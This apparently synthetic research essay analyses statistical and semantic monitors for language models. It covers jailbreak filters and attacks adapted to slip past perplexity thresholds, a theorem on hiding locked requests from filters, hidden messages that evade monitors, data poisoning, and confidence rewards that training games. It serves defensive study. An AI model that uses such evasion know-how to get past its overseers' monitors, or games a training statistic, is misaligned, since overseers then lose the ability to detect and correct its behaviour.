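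The measure can still mislead in both directions. Reasoning that leads convincingly to a wrong answer scores as well as reasoning that leads to the right one, and even a clear and honest explanation scores near zero if the reader model already knows the answer. Reasoning that produces a high gain for the model that wrote it may also be illegible to others, because the useful part could be a hidden message. The overseer therefore needs an independent reader capable enough to follow the reasoning, as with the steganographic gap.

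## When do they do better than monitors that read for meaning?

A content-blind statistic can do better than a semantic monitor when the signal isn't in the text's meaning, the monitor can't read the text, there is too much text to read, or the text might persuade the monitor to let it pass. The evidence is strongest for signals outside the meaning. For unreadable text and large volumes, the advantage has shrunk as semantic monitors have become cheaper and better at decoding. These statistics don't help detect a harmful request written in ordinary prose, because nothing about it is statistically unusual.

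### Signals outside the meaning

Statistical signals do better when the meaning of the text doesn't reveal what the monitor is looking for. Number lists from a model with a preference for owls contain no reference to owls, but a base model's likelihoods can still be used to distinguish them from the lists of a model that prefers trains. The check for stolen weights works for a similar reason, since whether a token matches the server's random seed has nothing to do with what the token means. With loops, the only advantage is efficiency, because a language model would easily notice a loop but a compression check finds it with less computation.

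### Text the monitor can't read

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers to recognise jailbreaks, then garbled the test prompts by swapping letters for digits, misspelling words and inserting invisible characters. The F1 score of Gemma-2B, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, fell from 0.97 to 0.69. The score of LightGBM, which builds decision trees from counts of short word or character sequences, fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

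LightGBM learns which words attackers use, so it isn't content-blind, although a few of its inputs are, such as the share of digits and a repetition statistic. A perplexity filter might have done badly on the same test because the researchers garbled the harmless prompts too, so the attacks and the harmless prompts would both have had high perplexity. A statistic can detect unreadable text, but that helps only if harmless users seldom send it.

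Whether a text is unreadable also depends on the monitor. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack called CodeChameleon, which encodes a harmful request and presents it as a programming task. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 3% of the prompts aimed at one open model, Meta's Llama Guard flagged 43%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 flagged 99%.

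### Too much text to read

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, measured the speed of a very cheap statistic. Their program looks up how common each token is in Wikipedia and compares this with how common it is in the passage:

deviation = log₂(rank in Wikipedia / rank in the passage)

The word "phosphorylation" ranks about 45,000th by frequency in Wikipedia. If it is the third most common word in a passage, its deviation is log₂ 15,000, or 13.9 bits. The full score also uses a probability based on the token's Wikipedia rank and, where available, the model's own probability. Scoring a million tokens takes 2.6 seconds on an ordinary processor.

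The statistic isn't very accurate. It detected errors in summaries with an AUC of 0.585 overall and 0.646 for names and other details that were missing from the source article. It did no better than guessing on reasoning errors written in ordinary vocabulary. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin say it is up to 100,000 times as fast as methods that compare several sampled answers, but they estimated the speed of those methods instead of measuring it. They recommend the statistic only for deciding which outputs need a closer look.

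The table compares it with monitors that take meaning into account. *StepShield* (2026) is a study of monitoring AI agents step by step.

| Check | Judges meaning? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Table lookup (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin) | No | 2.6 microseconds per token |
| Linear classifier on word counts (Majhi and colleagues) | Slightly | $0.17 per million prompts |
| LightGBM (Majhi and colleagues) | Slightly | $2.77 per million prompts |
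| Fine-tuned Gemma-2B (Majhi and colleagues) | Yes | $13.54 per million prompts |
| GPT-4.1-mini (*StepShield*) | Yes | $300 per million agent steps |
| o3 on prompts and replies (Xin and colleagues) | Yes | $9,600 per million conversations |

Gemma-2B took 48.5 milliseconds per prompt on a graphics processor. If the average prompt had 200 tokens, it took about 240 microseconds per token, about 90 times as long as the table lookup, and ran on more expensive hardware.

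An operator who runs the protected model can check meaning with a probe, which reuses activations the model has already computed and so needs far less computation than a separate monitor or a perplexity check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate monitor with 4 billion parameters. By the same rule of thumb (two operations per parameter), computing perplexity with GPT-2 Large, as NVIDIA's ready-made checks do, takes about 1.5 billion.

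Statistics still have the advantage on large volumes of text when there are no model activations to reuse. This is the case for a developer filtering three billion web pages that nobody has run a model on, and for an outside auditor who sees only a chatbot's replies.

### Monitors that a text could persuade

A compression ratio doesn't depend on what a text argues, whereas a language model used as a monitor reads any argument or instruction addressed to it.

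Xin and colleagues tested a related weakness with TAP, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a jailbreak until another judges that it has worked. With OpenAI's moderation filter in place, TAP succeeded 28.4% of the time. When it had to continue until the output also passed the filter, it succeeded 88.3% of the time, compared with 97.6% without the filter, and needed an average of 3.4 rounds instead of 2.0. TAP was searching for wording that passes rather than persuading the filter, which only gives scores and doesn't follow instructions. Still, the result shows that getting past a monitor that judges meaning can take little effort.

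A statistic's immunity to persuasion helps only if the persuasive message also has some measurable oddity, such as an unreadable suffix. A message that could persuade a monitor is usually fluent, so a perplexity filter would let it through too.

### Harmful requests in ordinary prose

A plain question about how to build a bomb has normal perplexity, compressibility and repetition. So does a harmful request in a fluent story, which is why the perplexity filter in the August 2026 audit detected none of the jailbreaks it processed.

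Detectors that learn what known attacks look like have a similar blind spot. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, tested several commercial and open-source ones with a benchmark called BELLS. As *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes, BELLS varies how harmful a request is separately from whether it uses a jailbreak. It has 990 direct prompts, a third each harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. Some of these are encoded, some tell a story, and some come from an automated attack. The score is in effect

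score = 0.25 × share of harmful jailbreaks caught + 0.25 × share of direct harmful prompts caught + 0.5 × (1 − false positive rate)

CeSIA found that general language models asked to "classify the following prompt as harmful or benign" scored better than the specialised detectors. Two of those detectors, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware. Some detectors flagged jailbreak templates even when the request inside was for a hot chocolate recipe. LLM Guard did well on some elaborate jailbreaks but caught none of the prompts in base64, a standard encoding, though even a count of characters per token would probably have flagged them.

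CeSIA ran these tests in January and February 2025 on only five specialised products, plus Llama Guard on direct prompts. Some of the products were built only to detect jailbreaks, so they could be expected to miss direct requests, but CeSIA argues that a deployed filter has to handle both. BELLS didn't include a perplexity or compression filter, but such a filter would also be weak on direct requests, because it doesn't assess what the user is asking for.

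A model may recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. CeSIA found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts and behaviour disagreed on about 30% of prompts, for instance when it called a question harmful but answered it anyway. A separate call to the same model can therefore add protection, but it roughly doubles the computation.

Xin and colleagues tested complete systems, with a filter checking both the prompt and the reply. They covered ten attacks, seven language models and six filters, none based on perplexity. They paired each of 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a bomb-making tutorial with one for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. The first two columns of figures below are for prompts without a jailbreak. The last column is for TAP attacks on Mistral-7B, which succeeded 98% of the time without a filter.

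| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | TAP attacks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 28% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 8% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 55% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 11% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 1% |

Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter, so Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, which tested models without filters, may have overstated the danger. PromptGuard caught almost all TAP attacks, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so this result doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. The other filters would probably have lower false positive rates on everyday traffic, where fewer harmless prompts touch on dangerous topics such as the history of bombs.

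Sometimes the meaning of the text isn't enough to detect misuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on agents that had encountered malicious instructions in an email or other tool result. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52, while those that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99. An instruction to forward a file can be harmless in itself, but it becomes a problem when it comes from someone other than the user and the agent obeys it.

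### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter catches 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. Then

attacks caught = 0.9 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

precision = 90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. On a benchmark with 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, the same filter would raise 90 true alarms and one false alarm, a precision of 99%. It would also get a BELLS score of 0.945 if it caught direct requests and jailbreaks equally well.

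Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 scores because an F1 score changes with the share of harmful items in the test. They instead report how much a monitor catches at a false positive rate below 10%. Even that limit is loose for a chatbot, because a 10% false positive rate would produce 100,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

### Reading only what the first filter flags

A semantic monitor can recheck the flagged prompts. Suppose it catches 95% of attacks, has a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first filter's.

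| Set-up | Prompts the semantic monitor reads | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic alone | 0 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Semantic monitor alone | 1,000,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Statistic, then semantic monitor | 10,089 | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |

At o3's measured price, the semantic monitor would cost $9,600 if it read everything and about $97 if it read only the flagged prompts. Precision rises because a false alarm now needs two independent mistakes. In terms of odds, each stage multiplies the odds of an attack by its detection rate divided by its false positive rate:

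(100 / 999,900) × (0.90 / 0.01) × (0.95 / 0.01) = 0.855

Odds of 0.855 to 1 are a probability of 46%.

*Agentic Security* (2026) shows that this gain disappears if the second stage repeats the first stage's mistakes. In the example, all 9,999 false alarms would remain. Real detectors share some errors but not all. In the tests by Majhi and colleagues, a word-count classifier and a small neural model shared only 23% of their errors. A statistic and a semantic monitor should also make many different errors, though an unfamiliar dialect could mislead both.

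The second stage can't catch the ten attacks that the first filter missed, because it never receives them. The loss is much larger if many attacks are in ordinary prose. If 60 of the 100 are, and the statistic flags only 1% of those, it catches about 37 attacks in total. The other 63 never reach the second monitor. Checking 10,000 of the unflagged prompts at random would find 0.6 of them on average.

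Majhi and colleagues measured such a loss in a pipeline that sent a prompt to the neural model only when LightGBM had low confidence. LightGBM misclassified about 72% of attacks from sources missing from the training data with high confidence, so these never reached the neural model. When the neural model checked every prompt, it caught 97.5% of the attacks, but the published rates imply that it also flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts in that test.

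The two-stage design is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to an object detector from 2001, in which a layer that needed little compute quickly rejected most candidates. *StepShield* uses fixed text patterns as its first stage. These patterns handled 74% of agent steps without a language model, which would reduce the bill for a million steps from $300 to about $77.

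Anthropic's system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, uses a probe as its first stage. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The probe could flag about 110 times as much traffic as the system would have refused because flagged traffic only received a second check. The system added 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation had. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had reported that the original system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the new system in about 198,000 attempts to break it.

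This probe classifies prompts by meaning, so it can flag harmful requests in ordinary prose, which a perplexity filter can't. A service could still use perplexity to add prompts to the second monitor's queue. At a false positive rate of 1%, that would add at most about 10,000 harmless prompts per million, and normal perplexity wouldn't exempt any prompt from being read.

### Unequal false alarms

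A low average false positive rate can hide a high rate for some users. If everyone sends the same number of harmless prompts, and a filter flags 0.5% of them for 90% of users and 5.5% for the other 10%, the average is 1%. That 10% of users gets 55% of the false alarms.

The best-known evidence of such a gap comes from detectors of machine-written text, many of which flag text with low perplexity. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

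The two sets of essays also differed in topic and in the age of their writers. To test the role of vocabulary, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays, and the false positive rate fell to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 57%. The cause therefore seems to be plain, predictable wording, which is common among people writing in a second language. (ChatGPT had by then rewritten both sets, so a perfect detector would have flagged them.)

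Later evidence confirms the problem but complicates the explanation, because making the English sound more native doesn't always reduce false positives. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after professional editing. On texts from 2018 to 2022, four detectors based on simple token statistics flagged at least 99.8% of the originals and flagged the edited versions just as often, so their thresholds seem to be wrong for academic prose in general. Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32% after editing, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 17% to 8%.

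Binoculars, which compares the probabilities of two language models, flagged almost none of the manuscripts. However, *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that Binoculars was only 68% accurate on essays by German and Spanish learners of English. Length may matter as well. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

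*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study in which sixteen systems were more likely to label learners' essays as machine-written. It also describes an audit in which only one of four detectors, a commercial one, could still recognise machine text when the false positive rate was capped at 0.5%.

Prompt filters usually flag text with high perplexity, so they may be less likely to flag plain English by non-native speakers. Their false alarms instead affect people who write in other languages or less common dialects, make many typos, or paste in code.

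### Checking text without reading it

Statistics can also protect privacy, because a program on the user's device can compute a compression ratio or repetition statistic and send the operator only the score. The program has to do this before encrypting the text, since properly encrypted text looks random regardless of its content. Perplexity requires a language model to process the text, but the model doesn't have to describe or judge it, and nobody has to see it.

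Storing a full list of exact per-token surprisals can let anyone with the same reference model recover the text, because few tokens at each position have exactly the same probability. Storing one rounded average per text reveals much less.

This privacy lasts only until a second stage reads the flagged text. In the example with a million prompts, a person or model would read 9,999 harmless prompts to recheck 90 attacks. If the false alarms were distributed as unequally as in the example with two user groups, more than half of those harmless prompts would come from a tenth of the users.

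## What happens when an adversary knows the statistic?

An adversary who knows which statistic an overseer uses can often find a text that passes the check and still does harm. The statistic still rules out many texts, which can make an attack weaker or more expensive. But it then constrains the adversary instead of identifying the attack. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Many texts pass any threshold that ordinary users could tolerate.
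2. The adversary can compute the statistic, or a close substitute, and search among those texts.
3. Some of those texts do what the adversary wants.

A filter that accepts nearly all ordinary prose leaves an attacker many passages to choose from. If ordinary prose has an entropy of 4 bits per token, there are about 2⁴⁰⁰ typical passages of 100 tokens, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them. The main exception is the check for stolen weights, which accepts so few versions of each reply that it limits how much an attacker can leak, even one who knows exactly how it works.

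### Users, data suppliers and models

Whether the other two premises hold depends on who the adversary is. An outside user can download GPT-2 or run gzip. If the operator scores prompts with the deployed model and hides its token probabilities, as ISM-2085 advises, the user has to estimate the score from a similar public model or from which prompts the service refuses. But many users don't need to search for a prompt that passes, because the role-play jailbreaks in the August 2026 audit already had ordinary perplexity. Pratap and colleagues call this a failure of deployment rather than design, because the detector was built for a different kind of attack.

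Someone who supplies training data can test it against the published filters of open datasets before posting it. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) estimated the most damage a supplier could do with examples that pass a filter for unusual data. Adding 3% poisoned examples could raise the error rate of a film-review classifier from 12% to 23%, but classifiers trained on two image datasets were resistant to the attack. All of these classifiers were far simpler than a language model.

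Whether the third premise holds depends on the supplier's aim. A supplier who wants the model to produce gibberish, as in the experiment with 250 poisoned documents, needs text that a perplexity filter would remove, but one who wants to spread a false claim doesn't need such text.

If the adversary is the model itself, its normal output already has low perplexity under its own probabilities, and a perfectly concealed message leaves no statistical trace. A model may be unable to work out the gzip ratio of a sentence before writing it, but an agent with ordinary tools can run gzip. If the statistic affects which outputs earn a reward, training can also produce outputs that evade it without the model intending to.

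### How much does the constraint cost an attacker?

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, measured this for outside users. They built a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and code:

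P(second token | first token) = count of the pair / count of the first token

They added one to the count of every pair, so an unseen pair gets a small probability instead of zero. A prompt passes if every window of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276. They chose this threshold so that 99.9% of windows from real text would pass.

The threshold is very loose. A model that guessed evenly among the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of only 32,000. But a stricter filter would reject more ordinary writing, which contains rare names and odd pairs of words. The filter accepted about 99.9% of prompts from a collection of instructions, but those prompts averaged 30 tokens. Longer prompts contain more windows, so the filter would probably reject them more often.

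Boreiko and colleagues then ran five automated attacks on ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 300 harmful requests. They tested each attack without the filter, unchanged against the filter, and modified so that its prompts had to pass the filter. The table gives average success rates. PRS is based on random search, and the last three attacks were designed to produce fairly fluent text.

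| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints an average of 9% for GCG in the middle column, but the ten figures it lists average 1%.)

Once the strongest attack was adapted, the filter lowered its success rate by only seven percentage points on average. The rate fell from 82% to 63% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama 3.1. A developer who ran only the test in the middle column would conclude that the filter had eliminated this attack.

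For Llama 2, adapting the PRS suffixes to the filter lowered their median bigram perplexity from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit. The adapted suffixes were only regular enough to pass the filter and were still not good English.

The filter also increased the computation an attacker needed, though not by much. On 50 of the requests to Llama 2, the median computation per attack rose by half and the success rate fell from 90% to 62%. A windowed filter that used Llama 2's own perplexity increased the computation nearly sevenfold, but the success rate was again 62%. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such a filter can look safer than it is, because researchers with limited budgets may give up before they find the attacks that work. They make a similar criticism of the encouraging adaptive test by Jain and colleagues, which used weaker search methods.

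A stricter threshold stops more attacks. When Boreiko and colleagues let the filter reject 5% of real text, the adapted PRS attack had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama 2. At that threshold, an operator that receives a million harmless prompts a day might block 50,000 or more of them. Even the loose threshold caused problems for some users. The filter rejected 0.3% of the harmful requests in English, but 29% of them when translated into German and 69% when translated into Finnish, because the bigram counts came from mostly English text.

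Published defences of many kinds, not only those based on perplexity, have often failed when researchers adapted attacks to them, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) report.

### What the intractability theorem proves

A better filter may not end this contest. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that, if time-lock puzzles exist, no filter much faster than the model it protects can work for every possible model.

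A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even for someone with many processors. The best-known one, from 1996, asks the solver to start with a number r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Cryptographers believe that anyone who knows only r and n has to do the squarings one after another. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know the two primes whose product is n. No one has proved that solvers can't find a shortcut too, and a large quantum computer could break this version by factoring n. Newer versions rely on problems that may resist quantum computers.

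The theorem starts with any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. It states that there is a model, and a second source of prompts, such that

- prompts from the second source make the model produce harmful output, and
- no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish the two sources.

In the proof, the sender hides a locked request in an innocent-looking prompt by using the request to choose between natural wordings. The model can run long enough to unlock it, but the filter can't, even though the filter has all the information it needs. Unlike most schemes for perfect concealment, this one doesn't require the sender and the model to share a secret.

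"Significantly faster" here means that if solving the puzzle takes t steps in sequence, the filter can take at most t^ε steps, where ε is some number below 1. If t is a million and ε is 1/2, for example, the filter can take at most a thousand steps. The result covers every filter within that limit, whether it computes a gzip ratio or judges meaning, and whether or not its design is public.

The theorem establishes that a vulnerable model exists, and Ball and colleagues construct one that detects locked requests and obeys them. It doesn't show that filters fail on the models now in use. Ball and colleagues defend relying on a constructed model by arguing that an outside regulator who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works on any model. That argument supports their case for giving auditors access to a model's weights. But an operator with good reason to think a model contains no such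 mechanism can't infer from the theorem that a filter will fail.

Accounts of the result have often been broader than this. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says it should hold for any filter-based system. The first version of the paper also had a sweeping title, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). The theorem also doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, and a filter that fails against a worst-case prompt may still stop most of the harmful prompts people actually send.

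Ball and colleagues sent 1,097 jailbreak prompts to two semantic filters. Llama Guard let through 34% and ShieldGemma 79%. Some simple ciphers raised these figures to about 88% and 92%. These experiments don't test the theorem directly, because the theorem is about prompts that look ordinary and enciphered text looks strange. A perplexity filter might have caught many of the enciphered prompts that the semantic filters missed.

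A second theorem covers filters that check a model's output. Even a filter that can run for longer than the model can't distinguish harmful from harmless output in the worst case, because the harm may take much longer to work out. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. This result also depends on a specially constructed model and a definition of harm constructed to go with it. The theorem doesn't rule out filtering output whose harm is easy to recognise.

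### When a statistic becomes a training target

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Experiments that reward a model for its own certainty show how this happens. Developers try such rewards because low entropy often goes with correct answers and can be computed without an answer key.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with five rewards based on its confidence or on agreement among its answers. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

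The way training went wrong depended on the formula. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for 10 tokens but 0.00003 for 100, so the model learned to write very short answers. Rewards for low average entropy led to repetition instead. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 1 bit, and the model adds 300 tokens of repeated text at 0.01 bits each. The average falls to

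(100 × 1 + 300 × 0.01) / 400 = 0.26 bits

although the answer is no better.

He et al. attribute the early gains to "sharpening", in which the reward strengthens whatever the model already favours. In a test on 25 individual problems, training changed whether the model's top answer was correct for only three of them. For the other 22, it mostly made the model more confident, whether the answer was right or wrong. On small, specialised datasets, the method could still improve a model without collapse.

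Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) saw the same rise and fall when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, they compared four rewards for certainty with an ordinary reward for passing tests.

| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Test reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | 5,300 |
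| Trajectory entropy (a measure of uncertainty) | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Repetition | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

A model trained with one of the certainty rewards briefly scored 16.6% on a programming benchmark, above the 15.4% reached with the test reward at step 100. With another certainty reward, the score had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Training seemed to progress steadily when judged by entropy alone, but length and repetition revealed a problem. However, 3% repetition stands out only when compared with the figure for normal training.

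These researchers wanted better answers and nobody was trying to deceive a monitor, but the same process could still make a monitor unreliable. If a developer penalises reasoning with high perplexity to keep it readable, training favours any text with low perplexity, including readable text that hides what the model is doing. Repeatedly discarding training runs that fail a check also selects for whatever passes it, but more slowly. A developer who wants to use a statistic as a warning therefore has a strong reason to keep it out of the reward.

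A threshold can also become outdated when training changes the model's entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, explains that rewarding successful answers makes their tokens more probable, which lowers entropy. The model then explores less, finds fewer new successes and reinforces an even narrower set of answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that larger falls in entropy were associated with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well. After such training, an alarm previously set to flag unusually confident output might flag normal answers, and a check for uncertain answers might miss more errors.

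Developers often try to limit the damage from an imperfect reward by penalising KL divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose that one response in a million gets a reward of a million by mistake. If training makes such responses 100 times as common, the average reward rises by about 100, although the model is no more useful. The KL divergence is only about 0.0005 bits per response, so the model looks almost unchanged.

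If the errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward, so this can't happen. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to be light-tailed, so they showed that the failure is possible but not that it is common. An auditor who uses KL divergence to measure how much training has changed a model could also be misled, because the average can be tiny even when one response in 10,000 has changed a lot.

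### What a defender can do

A secret reference model is meant to make the second premise false, because an adversary can't compute a number without knowing how the overseer computes it. Secrecy probably works better against a data supplier, who seldom learns which documents a filter removed, than against a user, who learns something from every refusal. *Randomized anagram revisited* studied a network intrusion detector with a secret setting and found that an attacker could recover the setting after briefly interacting with the detector. Knowing the setting made evasion easier than if there had been no secret. An adversary may not need the exact model either, since different models trained on similar text tend to assign low probability to the same passages. The poisoned examples in *AdvBDGen* (2024) scored as ordinary under both reference models tested. Ball and colleagues' theorem also applies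 to secret filters.

An operator can also set two thresholds, to flag text that is too predictable as well as text that is too surprising. This would catch attackers who overcorrect by making their text too predictable, and some hidden-message schemes that always choose likely words. NVIDIA's length-per-perplexity check shows that low perplexity gives some information about handwritten jailbreaks, although its false positive rate was high. But the most predictable text is often the best. In a test on documents that a chatbot retrieves to answer questions, *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found that a threshold low enough to catch the planted documents would penalise the most reliable genuine ones. The second threshold also adds false positives. To keep the total false positive rate at 1%, the operator might allow 0.5% on each side, and would then catch fewer of the surprising attacks. Neither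 threshold catches an adversary whose text falls in the middle of the normal range.

Using several statistics together shrinks the set of texts that pass, because a text changed to pass one check may fail another. In Jin and colleagues' results, for example, the models that achieved very low entropy became more repetitive. The PRS suffixes that just satisfied the bigram filter still had a median perplexity of 56,338 under Llama 2, so a perplexity filter might have flagged many of them. That helps only until the attacker adapts to both filters. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed that poisoned data could get past several kinds of anomaly detector, including ones based on nearest neighbours and on training loss. Combining statistics helps least when they measure nearly the same thing, as two perplexities do. It can also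 increase false alarms. Five checks that each flag 1% of harmless prompts could together flag up to 5%, and a fluent jailbreak may still pass all five.

Random audits don't depend on a statistic at all. The overseer picks some texts by chance and examines them with a slow, careful method, such as a powerful model or a person. An adversary can't write a text that is less likely to be picked. Because the overseer examines only a few texts, the method can be as slow as the model or slower, which places it outside Ball and colleagues' first theorem, though not their second. If the overseer audits a share f of texts and recognises an attack with probability d, the chance of catching at least one of k attacks is

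1 − (1 − f × d)^k

With f at 1% and d at 90%, a single attack has a 0.9% chance of being caught, and a campaign of 300 attacks has a 93% chance of being caught at least once. These figures are calculated rather than measured in the field, and they assume that the overseer's successes and failures are independent. If the careful method never recognises an attack, d is zero and no number of audits will catch it.

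Audits are therefore more useful against a user who has to try many prompts, or a model that misbehaves often, than against a single harmful act. They are almost useless for finding a few poisoned documents. If 250 of three billion web pages are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 0.1% chance of including one.
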